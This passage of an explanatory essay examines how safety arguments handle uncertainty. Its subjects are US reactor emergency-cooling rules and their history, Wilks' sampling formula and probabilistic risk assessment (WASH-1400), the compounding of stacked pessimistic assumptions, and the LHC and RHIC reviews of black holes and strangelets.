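| Highest cladding temperature | No more than 2,200 °F (1,204 °C) | Brittle cladding and a runaway reaction with steam |
| Oxidation of the cladding | Nowhere more than 17% of its original thickness | Tubes that shatter when cold water reaches them |
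| Hydrogen from the cladding | No more than 1% of what all the cladding around the fuel could produce | An explosion |
| Shape of the core | Still coolable | Fuel that water can no longer reach |
| Long-term cooling | Temperature stays low while decay heat continues | A second overheating, days or months later |

Hot zirconium takes oxygen from steam, which leaves zirconium oxide and hydrogen and releases more heat. Appendix K requires analysts to calculate the speed of this reaction with an equation that Louis Baker and Louis Just published in 1962:

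w² = 33.3 × 10⁶ × t × exp(−45,500 ÷ RT)

Here w is the zirconium consumed, in milligrams per square centimetre of surface, t is the time in seconds, T is the temperature in kelvins, and R is the gas constant, 1.987 calories per mole per kelvin. With steam on the outside only, a tube wall 0.57 mm thick reaches 17% oxidation after about 11 minutes at 2,200 °F, or about a minute and a half at 2,600 °F. The reaction also heats the metal, so a core that gets much hotter than the limit may heat itself faster than the water can cool it.

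Oxygen that dissolves in the metal makes it brittle. Hotter metal dissolves more oxygen, so the 17% limit works only with a limit on temperature. The emergency water then causes thermal shock when it reaches the hot tubes. According to the NRC, brittle cladding could shatter and release much of the fuel, and the core could lose the regular arrangement that lets water flow through it. Appendix K also requires analysts to assume that steam reacts with the inside of any tube that swells and bursts, and that there is always enough steam to feed the reaction. With both sides reacting, the same wall at 2,200 °F reaches 17% in less than three minutes.

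The hydrogen limit is very strict by comparison. A core with 20 tonnes of zirconium around its fuel could produce about 880 kg of hydrogen, so the 1% limit allows about 9 kg. Spread evenly through a containment building of 60,000 cubic metres, that would make up less than 0.2% of the gas, which is less than a twentieth of the roughly 4% hydrogen needs to burn in air. A pocket near the break could have a higher concentration.

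### Where the margin is

As of 2007, Palo Verde's safety analysis gave a peak cladding temperature of 2,110 °F, only 90 °F below the limit. Most of the safety margin lies elsewhere. Some comes from the assumed inputs, such as the decay heat, the size of the break and a failed generator. Some comes from the model, which treats some emergency water as lost and leaves out some cooling that would probably occur. The rest is the gap between the limit and actual failure. Zirconium alloy melts at about 3,360 °F, roughly 1,160 °F above the limit, but it becomes brittle well before it melts, so this gap is smaller than the melting point suggests.

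The safety margin turned out to be even smaller for old fuel. The 17% oxidation limit came from tests on cladding that had never been in a reactor. Cladding absorbs hydrogen over years of use, which can make it brittle at a lower level of oxidation. NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new limits because research had identified new ways for cladding to become brittle. Twelve years later, 17% is still the limit in section 50.46, which the NRC last amended in 2007.

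This fails the fourth condition, a correct danger limit. Pessimistic inputs can make up for a limit that is too high, so the failure does not make the reactors unsafe. If real decay heat is well below the prescribed figure, the cladding will stay cooler and oxidise less than the calculation predicts. But this protection depends on how much spare margin a plant has, and nobody designed the extra 20 percent on decay heat to cover brittle old cladding. If a company persuaded the NRC to remove that 20 percent as outdated, old fuel could lose protection it needs.

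The choice of limit is also partly a matter of policy. A petition reproduced by FR Tracker asked the NRC to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with limits on the share of fuel rods that burst, 1% in a small break and 10% in a large one. The petition cited German practice.

### Why people trusted the procedure

The assumptions are public, so a critic can object to one of them without disputing the whole conclusion. For example, someone who thinks the 20 percent margin for decay heat is too small can point to the measurements. The rule also leaves a company less room to choose convenient values, since the company must use the prescribed oxidation equation even if it prefers a milder one. Another engineer with the plant's data can repeat the calculation and should get a similar answer.

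Outsiders have found this harder than it sounds. The calculation needs large computer programs and detailed plant data, much of which belongs to the manufacturers. Appendix K approves a formula for heat transfer by citing a page of Westinghouse's "proprietary" testimony. The NRC can examine such material, but members of the public may have to rely on the NRC's judgment.

The rule also requires companies to report errors in their models at least once a year. If the resulting changes in peak temperature add up to more than 50 °F, they must report within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. Errors in opposite directions do not cancel, so one that raises the peak by 30 °F and another that lowers it by 30 °F count as 60 °F. These requirements do not address errors in the argument that nobody has noticed.

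Approval under Appendix K does not require agreement on how likely an accident is. Two engineers may disagree by a factor of a thousand about how often a 30-inch pipe will break, yet both can accept that the calculated temperature is 2,110 °F. This mattered in the early 1970s, when reactors had run for too few years to show how often large pipes break, and it still helps when the parties distrust each other's estimates.

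Regulators still judge likelihood when they choose which accidents to include. The list includes the rupture of the largest pipe but leaves out the rupture of the reactor vessel, which emergency cooling might be unable to handle. Regulators rely on strict manufacture and inspection to make vessel rupture extremely unlikely. They may be right, but that is a claim about probability, and a pipe-break calculation that stays within 2,200 °F provides no evidence for it.

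### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

The AEC issued interim rules in June 1971, with a temperature limit of 2,300 °F. Shortly before, in small-scale tests in Idaho, experimenters had broken a pipe in a model reactor with an electrically heated core, and nearly all the emergency water had escaped through the break. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged the rules on behalf of a coalition of environmental organisations. The public hearing lasted from January 1972 to July 1973 and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

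The group's main witnesses, the physicist Henry Kendall and the economist Daniel Ford, objected that no realistic test had shown that emergency cooling would work. They argued that the computer models were unproven and that the Idaho results gave a reason to doubt them. The manufacturers and the AEC's regulatory staff replied that the model vessel, only about nine inches across, was too small and too simple to represent a power reactor. They also argued that the calculations were pessimistic enough to cover what was unknown. Both replies had some merit. Steam and water do behave differently in a narrow vessel, and the rules already required analysts to leave out of their calculations any water injected while coolant was escaping. But even if the vessel's size made the tests misleading, that was no evidence that a full-sized system would work.

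Other objections concerned the cladding. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which the AEC funded, testified that swollen tubes could block the flow of water and that the 2,300 °F limit left too little protection against brittleness. The final rules lowered the limit to 2,200 °F and added the 17% limit on oxidation. The lower temperature limit made more difference than it appears to, because by the Baker-Just equation the cladding takes about 1.75 times as long to oxidise to a given depth at 2,200 °F as at 2,300 °F.

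The manufacturers complained that the rules were already too strict and would force some reactors to run below full power for no real gain in safety. In answer to both sides, the AEC accepted that knowledge was incomplete and kept the pessimistic assumptions for that reason, but it continued to license reactors while it waited for better experiments. In December 1978, experimenters finally caused a deliberate loss of coolant in a small working reactor in Idaho, and the emergency system cooled its core.

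The critics were right that pessimistic assumptions cannot wholly replace an understanding of the physics. More decay heat is always worse for the cladding, but an analyst needs some of that understanding to tell which assumptions about steam and water in a damaged core are pessimistic.

### The rule in late 2026

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The agency issued its proposal for reactor licensing on 1 July 2026. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) quotes the chairman, Ho Nieh, saying the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". Public comments were due by 31 August.

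The proposal would keep section 50.46 and add a voluntary alternative, 50.46a, which divides pipe breaks at a "transition break size". Smaller breaks would remain design-basis accidents under roughly the present assumptions, while larger ones would become "beyond-design-basis". Companies would still have to analyse the larger breaks, up to the complete rupture of the largest pipe, and show that the fuel stays coolable. But they could use a best estimate without allowing for its uncertainty, assume that outside electricity is available, and count on some equipment that does not meet the strictest safety standards.

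For existing pressurised water reactors, the transition size would be the cross-section of the largest pipe connected to the main cooling loop, which usually has an inside diameter of 10 or 11 inches. The worst accident under the present rule has a break with about 15 times that area, because the main pipes are about 30 inches across and water escapes from both ends of the broken pipe. The NRC started with the break size that an expert panel expected about once in 100,000 years of reactor operation, then increased it to allow for uncertainty and other causes of failure.

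This would make the decision depend on an agreed probability again. The agency has tried to support that probability with newer calculations and a review of operating experience, which suggest that large breaks are no more frequent than the panel thought. It also acknowledges that the original studies produced "representative and not bounding estimates". Each existing plant would therefore have to show that the transition size suits it, given its own earthquake risk, and keep inspecting the welds in its largest pipes. New designs would have to justify their own transition size.

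The proposed 50.46a would also move the temperature and oxidation limits from the regulation into guidance, so companies could propose other limits without asking for an exemption. Since 1973 regulators have understood a coolable core as one in which the fuel pellets stay inside the cladding. The proposal would allow some fuel to escape if the company can show that the escaped fuel stays cool wherever it settles. The NRC's expert panel thought fairly simple bounding calculations could address the main consequences of escaped fuel. The agency says that the models and tests for a more detailed demonstration do not yet exist, and it has set no limit on how much fuel may escape.

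None of this is in force yet, and section 50.46 and Appendix K remain the law until the commissioners approve a final version. Nieh expected them to review one around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In October 2026 the NRC completed a different rule, which lets companies reuse data from government reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes the agency as saying that this rule leaves the underlying requirements unchanged.

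The NRC published new rules for hearings that challenge a licence on 3 November 2026, and they apply to cases announced from 3 December. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the rules set strict deadlines and no longer require the agency's staff to compile a file of documents for each hearing. An outsider who wants to check a company's calculation will probably have less time and fewer documents.

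## Best-estimate probability models and the cost of stacked pessimism

Since 1988, American reactor companies have been able to replace most of the pessimistic assumptions prescribed by Appendix K with a method called "best estimate plus uncertainty". This method still assumes that a cooling pipe breaks. A probabilistic risk assessment instead estimates how often pipes break, how often the emergency pumps fail, and how often both happen together.

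### Why 59 runs are enough

A computer model of the accident has many uncertain inputs, such as the decay heat and how well the fuel conducts it. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, draws a value for each at random, runs the model and records the peak cladding temperature, then repeats the process with new draws. Each run of a detailed model takes time, so companies want to know the smallest number of runs they need.

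The statistician Samuel Wilks worked out the answer in the 1940s. Let T be the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. Nobody knows T, but each run has a 0.95 chance of staying below it, so n independent runs all stay below it with a probability of 0.95ⁿ. In every other case at least one run reaches T, and the highest run is then an upper limit for at least 95% of outcomes. To be 95% confident of this, the analyst needs:

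0.95ⁿ < 0.05.

With 58 runs the left-hand side is 0.051, and with 59 it is 0.0485. The highest result from 59 runs therefore bounds 95% of outcomes with 95% confidence. Covering 99% of outcomes with the same confidence takes 299 runs. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula, so a model with fifty uncertain inputs needs no more runs than a model with five. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced the formula to nuclear engineering in the early 1990s.

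The 59-run method usually sets the limit higher than necessary. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) tested it on a bell curve, whose 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the average. The method put the limit at 2.313, about 41% too high. An analyst can get closer by doing 93 runs and taking the second-highest result.

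The limit also varies by chance from one set of runs to the next. Pál and Makai, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, point out that an analyst who repeats the analysis may well get a higher limit. If both sets have 59 runs, the chance is one half. A company that ran two sets and reported the lower maximum would have only about 90% confidence, although its report would look the same as one based on a single set. The formula also changes when a plant has to meet several limits at once. The analyst needs 124 runs to cover temperature, oxidation and hydrogen together.

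A more basic objection is that the sample can miss outcomes above the limit. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) describes an imaginary device with 2,500 possible states, about 1% of which clearly violate a safety limit. A random sample of 59 states misses all the violations more than half the time. Even with 90 states, the paper found no violation in 45% of cases. The formula's guarantee still holds, because at least 95% of the states are safe, but a safety analyst would want to know about the 1% that are not.

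### Why the regulators allowed it

By 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had fourteen years of experiments showing that real cladding would stay much cooler than Appendix K calculations predicted. In *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), the NRC staff explained that Appendix K's assumptions had restricted how some plants could operate, and that realistic calculations could relax these restrictions without making the plants less safe. They also complained that Appendix K had drawn effort away from real safety questions and into analyses "with assumptions known to be nonphysical".

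A realistic model should match the average of the experimental data rather than its pessimistic edge. If analysts leave out a physical effect, they should normally widen the stated uncertainty rather than add a pessimistic correction. They need not combine conditions that cannot occur together, such as the uneven power of new fuel and the decay heat of old fuel. Analysts model the behavior of the steam and water realistically, but they must still start from the same pessimistic assumptions as before about pipe breaks and a single equipment failure.

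The rule requires a "high probability" of staying within the limits, which in practice usually means 95%. That leaves up to a 5% chance of exceeding 2,200 °F, but only in an accident that may never happen. If such an accident happened once in 100,000 years of operation, the cladding would exceed the limit at most about once in two million years. Defending a figure like that requires an estimate of how often the accident happens.

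### A small event tree

An event tree starts with a failure and branches at each point where a safety system could work or fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. Two emergency pumps should start, and either one is enough. Each fails one time in 100, so if they fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000. The pumps draw on a tank that eventually runs dry, and the operators must then switch them to the water that has collected on the floor. The operators miss this step one time in 500. If the core melts, the containment building fails one time in ten.

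| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| A pump starts, operators switch the supply | 0.001 × 0.9999 × 0.998 | About 1 in 1,000, no melting |
| A pump starts, operators miss the switch, building holds | 0.001 × 0.9999 × 0.002 × 0.9 | 1 in 560,000 |
| A pump starts, operators miss the switch, building fails | 0.001 × 0.9999 × 0.002 × 0.1 | 1 in 5 million |
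| Both pumps fail, building holds | 0.001 × 0.0001 × 0.9 | 1 in 11 million |
| Both pumps fail, building fails | 0.001 × 0.0001 × 0.1 | 1 in 100 million |

The last four rows add up to about one core melt per 480,000 reactor-years. About 95% of that risk comes from the missed switch, so making the switch automatic would improve safety much more than adding a third pump, which would have almost no effect. A worst-case calculation that assumed one failed pump would not have shown this.

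The probabilities on the branches often come from fault trees. The analyst starts with a failure, such as "the pump does not start", and traces every combination of dead batteries, stuck valves and maintenance errors that could cause it. The analyst can then estimate how often the whole system fails from records of how often its parts fail.

The weak point is multiplying 1 in 100 by 1 in 100. Suppose that one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as contaminated fuel in a shared tank. Both pumps then fail about one time in 900 instead of one in 10,000, and the frequency of core melts rises by almost half. Engineers call such pump failures common-cause failures, and their frequency is hard to estimate because they are rare.

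### WASH-1400 and the Lewis review

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published an upper bound on the consequences of a large reactor accident. It didn't estimate the probability of one, because nobody then thought such an estimate was possible. In 1972 it asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a study to estimate both. About 60 people worked on the study for three years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400.

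Rasmussen's team put the frequency of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and said the probabilities could be off by a factor of five either way. Most melts would kill nobody soon afterwards. The executive summary estimated that 100 reactors would cause an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths once in a million years, about as often as a meteor would kill that many people. It put a nearby resident's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion.

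After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, thought event trees and fault trees were sound and the NRC should use them more. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, which raised the figure, but had dealt poorly with common-cause failures, which probably lowered it. The reviewers were sure the error bounds were "greatly understated" and that a factor of five was too small.

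The reviewers' best example is the chance that three neighbouring control rods all fail to enter a boiling-water reactor. A single rod failed about one time in 10,000. If the rods were independent, all three would fail one time in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred affected all of them, the chance would be one in a million. Rasmussen's team treated these as a lower and an upper bound and took the geometric mean, one in a billion. An ordinary average would have been 500 times higher. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind", since nobody had any reason to think the truth lay midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. A German reactor had failed a test of its whole emergency shutdown system. From that one failure, the reviewers estimated that such systems fail four to five times as often as WASH-1400 had assumed.

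Joseph Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, sent Congress a statement withdrawing the commission's endorsement of the executive summary. The commission no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable, but it still supported wider use of the method. Interviewed for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed that the study had understated its uncertainty. Even an industry-side defence, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. It also argued that the core-melt estimate was most likely 12 times too high.

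### Predicted and actual core melts

Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compared predicted core-melt rates with the record. Risk assessments for most existing plants gave between one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years and one in 100,000. The world had accumulated 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years by then, so even the higher rate implies only one melt or slightly more. There had been three core-melt accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), or five melted cores if the three at Fukushima are counted separately.

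Sornette and his co-authors warn that there are too few accidents to draw firm conclusions, although the record looks bad for the models. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the probability of three or more accidents would still be between 8% and 19%. The record also fits the pessimistic end of WASH-1400's range, one in 4,000, at which the expected number of accidents is between 2.5 and 3.8.

Large releases of radioactivity are harder to explain. The plant studies implied an expected total of about 0.1 so far, but there had been at least two, which would have a probability of about 1 in 100 or less. However, the estimates were for water-cooled reactors of the common Western kind, and Chernobyl had a very different design. Excluding Chernobyl leaves one accident, Fukushima, and the chance of one on these figures was roughly 1 in 10.

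Fukushima also shows how a model can go wrong. The earthquake cut off the plant's outside electricity, and the tsunami it caused flooded the emergency generators. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) argues that the usual models assume the events that start accidents are independent of the state of the plant's protection. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) collects published estimates for several plants, including an average for Surry in Virginia of one core melt in 25,000 reactor-years, with a 90% range from one in 7,700 to one in 147,000. These figures cover only failures that begin inside the plant, so they exclude earthquakes and floods.

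Sornette and colleagues also studied 99 nuclear accidents between 1952 and 2009. The chance of a loss greater than S dollars was proportional to 1/S^0.7, so a loss ten times as large was only about five times as rare. They estimated that the older risk curves understated the frequency of billion-dollar losses by a factor of about a hundred. The comparison is rough because the list mixes power reactors with other nuclear facilities. But in a larger set of 174 accidents, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) found that Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60% of all the damage since 1946, so the total as of 2010 was less than half of what it became after Fukushima.

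### How pessimism compounds

Several moderately pessimistic choices can together produce an extreme result. This is a problem with going back to pessimistic values for everything, even if probability models can be this far off.

Suppose that a risk is the product of n independent factors, such as the amount of a chemical released, the share that people inhale and its potency. Suppose also that each factor is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and that each logarithm has the same average, μ, and the same standard deviation, σ. A careful analyst sets every factor at its 95th percentile, where the logarithm is μ + 1.645σ. Multiplying factors adds their logarithms, so the stacked result lies 1.645nσ above the average. But the standard deviation of the true total is only √n × σ, because some factors will be high when others are low. The stacked result is therefore

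1.645nσ ÷ (√n × σ) = 1.645√n

standard deviations above the average. For four factors that is 3.29, or about the 99.95th percentile. For ten it is 5.2.

The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the logarithms of each pair of factors have correlation ρ, it becomes 1.645√n ÷ √(1 + (n − 1)ρ) standard deviations. The table gives the chance that the true risk exceeds the stacked figure.

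| Number of factors | Independent | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 59 | 1 in 35 |
| 4 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 215 | 1 in 53 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 75 |

With perfect correlation, the chance stays at 1 in 20 however many factors there are, so stacking adds no extra pessimism. Negative correlation makes stacking more pessimistic than it would be if the factors were independent. An analyst who stacks ten cautious values may therefore get an absurdly pessimistic result or only a fairly cautious one, depending on correlations that nobody has measured.

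The overstatement can also be very large. If each factor's 95th percentile is three times its median, multiplying the 95th percentiles of four independent factors gives 81 times the product's median, while the product's own 95th percentile is only 9 times that median. With ten factors, the stacked figure is about 1,800 times the true 95th percentile.

### The case against stacked pessimism

Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), accused American health regulators of routinely stacking pessimistic assumptions. They mainly criticised the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) estimates of cancer risk. The agency often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. To estimate the risk to the most exposed person, it assumed that someone spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. It counted benign tumours in test animals along with malignant ones, and it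 converted doses from mice to people by surface area instead of weight, which made the estimated risk about 13 times higher.

Each pessimistic assumption can be defended, but multiplying five independent factors, each set at twice its expected value, gives 32 times the expected risk. For the dry-cleaning fluid perchloroethylene, analysts who tried two plausible values for each of three factors got risk estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000. The EPA's standard procedure would give the highest of these estimates.

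Nichols and Zeckhauser's more important point is that regulators exaggerate some risks more than others. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as B, but the regulator overstates A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then appears two and a half times as dangerous as A. If the regulator bans B and people switch to A, more of them get cancer. Regulators tend to exaggerate the least understood risks the most, so those risks attract the most money.

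Estimating two risks by different standards nearly affected the removal of lead from petrol. The EPA's estimate for lead included only harms documented at about the levels people were exposed to. It left out women's heart disease because the study linking lead to blood pressure had found a statistically significant effect only in men. Critics argued that removing lead would put more benzene, which causes cancer, into the air. The benzene estimate came from workers with exposures more than 1,000 times higher, and assumed that the risk fell in a straight line with the dose. The case for removing lead still prevailed because lead's estimated harm was much larger, at possibly 5,000 deaths a year, compared with fewer than four cancers from petrol-station benzene.

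The two authors would use the expected risk instead. If scientists think there is a 90% chance that a chemical causes cancer in 1 person in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it does so in 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is 1.9 in 100,000, about a fifth of the pessimistic figure but nearly twice the most likely one. A society that particularly fears cancer can spend more to prevent each case without overestimating the number of cases.

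In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration disputed the idea that risk experts are overcautious. The factor of 32 holds only if the inputs are independent. If people who breathe in more of a chemical also tend to be more sensitive to it, the expected risk is higher than the product of the averages, and the exaggeration is smaller.

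The complaint about stacked pessimism is strongest where a regulator has to rank dangers or divide a budget. It has less force against a calculation like LA-602, which only had to show that the air would not burn. The extra pessimism does little harm when a stacked bound stays below the danger limit, but when the bound exceeds it, people may spend heavily on precautions against a danger that does not exist.

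Reactor regulation also had trouble ranking risks. WASH-1400 found that small leaks, routine disturbances and operator errors contributed much of the risk. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and rules still did not reflect this. The accident at Three Mile Island six months later involved a small leak and operator errors.

### False precision, and using both methods

Calculating an expected risk requires probabilities that may be little better than guesses. Nichols and Zeckhauser concede that neither theory nor experiment can show which model of cancer at low doses is right, yet their method needs a probability for each model. Rasmussen's team faced the same difficulty with the control rods and produced an estimate of one in a billion. In a 1975 press release, the NRC called the study's estimate of the risks "objective and meaningful", but it disowned the overall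 figure a little over three years later.

Lewis and his co-authors did not reject expert guesses in general. They noted that betting odds at racecourses, which are also opinions, are remarkably accurate over many races. But bettors see thousands of races, and nobody has comparable experience of ruptured reactor vessels. Where data were scarce, the reviewers preferred an upper and a lower bound to a single number, as long as the two were close enough to be useful. Nichols and Zeckhauser, who wanted scientists to report the whole range, could answer that a regulator who hears only the upper bound also gets a single number with no indication of its uncertainty.

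Reactor regulators ended up using both methods for different jobs. In 1979 the NRC told its staff that they could use WASH-1400's probabilities to compare designs or accident sequences, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. Such comparisons are more reliable than absolute estimates because an error that affects both sides partly cancels. For instance, the study had traced much of the core-melt risk in one pressurised water reactor to a check valve, which was clearly worth fixing even without knowing the exact frequency of core melts. By 1978 the reactors with that problem had dealt with it.

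According to Sornette and his co-authors, most countries now require a probabilistic assessment, and the United States has used such assessments since 1995 to complement its prescribed accident calculations. Whether a design is acceptable still depends on those calculations, while the probabilities help in deciding what to inspect or repair and which rules to relax. An American company that wants to relax a requirement based on a risk assessment generally has to show both that the estimated risk would barely rise and that enough safety margin would remain. The NRC's 2026 proposal for large pipe breaks would give probability a larger role.

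## Collider safety reviews and the chance that the argument is wrong

Reactor analysts know what the reactor contains, even when they don't know how hot the fuel will get. Physicists build particle colliders to find out what happens at energies they have never been able to study closely, so a safety review of a new collider has to consider particles that may not exist and theories that may be false. The set of admissible inputs therefore has to include possible laws of nature, whereas for the sea wall it included only water heights.

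The problem reached the public in 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a black hole. Eric Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote a comment to calm these fears, but that it also mentioned another danger, the strangelet. The press took up the strangelet even though Wilczek had called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". Wilczek and three other physicists then wrote a safety review for Brookhaven.

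In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues examined black holes, strangelets and a collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy, which would spread at the speed of light. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. Strangelets could consume the Earth only if strange matter were stable in bulk and lumps the size of a nucleus lasted long enough to do harm. The lumps would also need a negative charge to attract ordinary nuclei, and the collider would have to be able to make them. The reviewers thought each of these conditions unlikely, especially the last.

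The reviewers would not consider every conceivable departure from known physics, however. "No limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions," they wrote. They assumed that the laws of physics would not break down in bizarre ways under conditions only slightly different from those already explored. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, but it means that the bound depends partly on the reviewers' judgment of what is bizarre.

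Reviewers can rely less on any one such judgement by assuming it is wrong and checking whether harm would still follow, much as reactor rules require analysts to assume that an emergency pump fails. The 2008 reviews of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) used this approach for black holes.

### Black holes, with each reassurance withdrawn

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, designed the LHC to collide protons with a combined energy of 14 TeV (trillion electronvolts). That is about the energy of two colliding mosquitoes, packed into a space far smaller than an atom. According to Einstein's theory of gravity, this is far too little energy to make a black hole. Jaffe and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about RHIC, where they calculated that gravity would be no more than 10⁻²² times as strong as the nuclear force.

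*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reasons for thinking that present-day accelerators could not make black holes. In some theories, space has extra dimensions too small to notice, and gravity becomes much stronger over very short distances. If one of these theories is right, the LHC might produce microscopic black holes.

If a collider did produce a microscopic black hole, Stephen Hawking's calculations from the 1970s imply that it would evaporate almost at once by emitting radiation, in roughly 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Nobody has observed this radiation. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, concede that Hawking's original derivation used assumptions that seem to be invalid, although physicists have since reached the same result by other routes. They also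 give a more general reason to expect rapid decay. Quantum mechanics lets a heavy object decay unless a conservation law forbids it, and no conservation law would stop a black hole made from quarks from turning back into ordinary particles.

Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast a black hole could grow inside the Earth if it were stable, using assumptions that made the growth as fast as the physics allowed. They assumed that some black holes would stay in the Earth, although most would leave the collider faster than the Earth's escape velocity of 11 km per second. They also assumed that a black hole would absorb the whole of every nucleus it captured. They treated rock as a fluid, so that melting could not make the growth faster than calculated.

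How long a black hole would take to do noticeable harm to the Earth depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. If this crossover distance is less than about 20 nanometres, roughly the width of a hundred atoms, the harm would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime. In theories with eight or more dimensions, counting time as one, it would take around 100 billion years. With six dimensions, the calculation gives a minimum of only tens of thousands of years, so slow growth is no protection in that case.

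For those cases the evidence comes from space. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays, which are fast protons and other nuclei, have hit the Earth with at least the energy of an LHC collision. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, equate this to about a hundred thousand LHC programmes. But a cosmic ray strikes a target at rest, so anything it makes keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and may pass straight through the Earth, whereas some of a collider's products could be slow enough to stay. A charged black hole would stop in the Earth, or in the Sun if its mass were above about 7 TeV, and both have survived. A neutral one could escape even the Sun, but not a heavy white dwarf, the dense remnant of a star. For white dwarfs, Giddings and Mangano reversed their worst case and assumed that black holes grow as slowly as possible and that cosmic rays are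 mostly heavy nuclei, which produce fewer of them. Even then, if the crossover distance were above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would destroy white dwarfs long before they reached the ages of a billion years or more that astronomers observe. Below 20 nanometres, slow growth protects the Earth, so the two arguments together cover every crossover distance. Neutron stars, which are denser still, provide a further check. For strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues relied on the survival of the Moon, which has no atmosphere and has undergone about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz relied on the rarity of supernovae, because a dangerous strangelet inside a star would cause an explosion resembling a supernova.

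A dangerous black hole would have to be both stable and neutral, and these properties are hard to combine. Most black holes would start with an electric charge, because quarks have one. The known process by which a black hole loses its charge rests on much the same quantum principles as evaporation, so a theory that rules out evaporation would probably leave the charge in place. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which one process happens without the other, but they did not claim that present knowledge strictly rules this out. Ellis and colleagues, a group of five that included Mangano, wrote that stable black holes "present no conceivable danger". This is a stronger claim, since Giddings and Mangano had just examined at length how such black holes might be dangerous.

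A more powerful collider needs a new safety calculation, as larger bombs did. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) repeats the calculation for a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's energy and rules out stable black holes that carry a charge.

### The chance of a flawed argument

All these arguments could contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a safety report never gives the probability of a catastrophe. It gives the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound (A no longer stands for the set of inputs). Then:

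P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe. The total is:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 = about 0.000001.

The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the argument. If the report had put the risk at one in a trillion, or at zero, as in a worst-case bound, the total would still be about one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster, but a mistake somewhere in the argument is far more likely than that.

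When the reported risk is already close to zero, doubt about the argument raises the total risk estimate, because the true risk can hardly be any lower. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that for ordinary risks, a flaw in the argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than reported.

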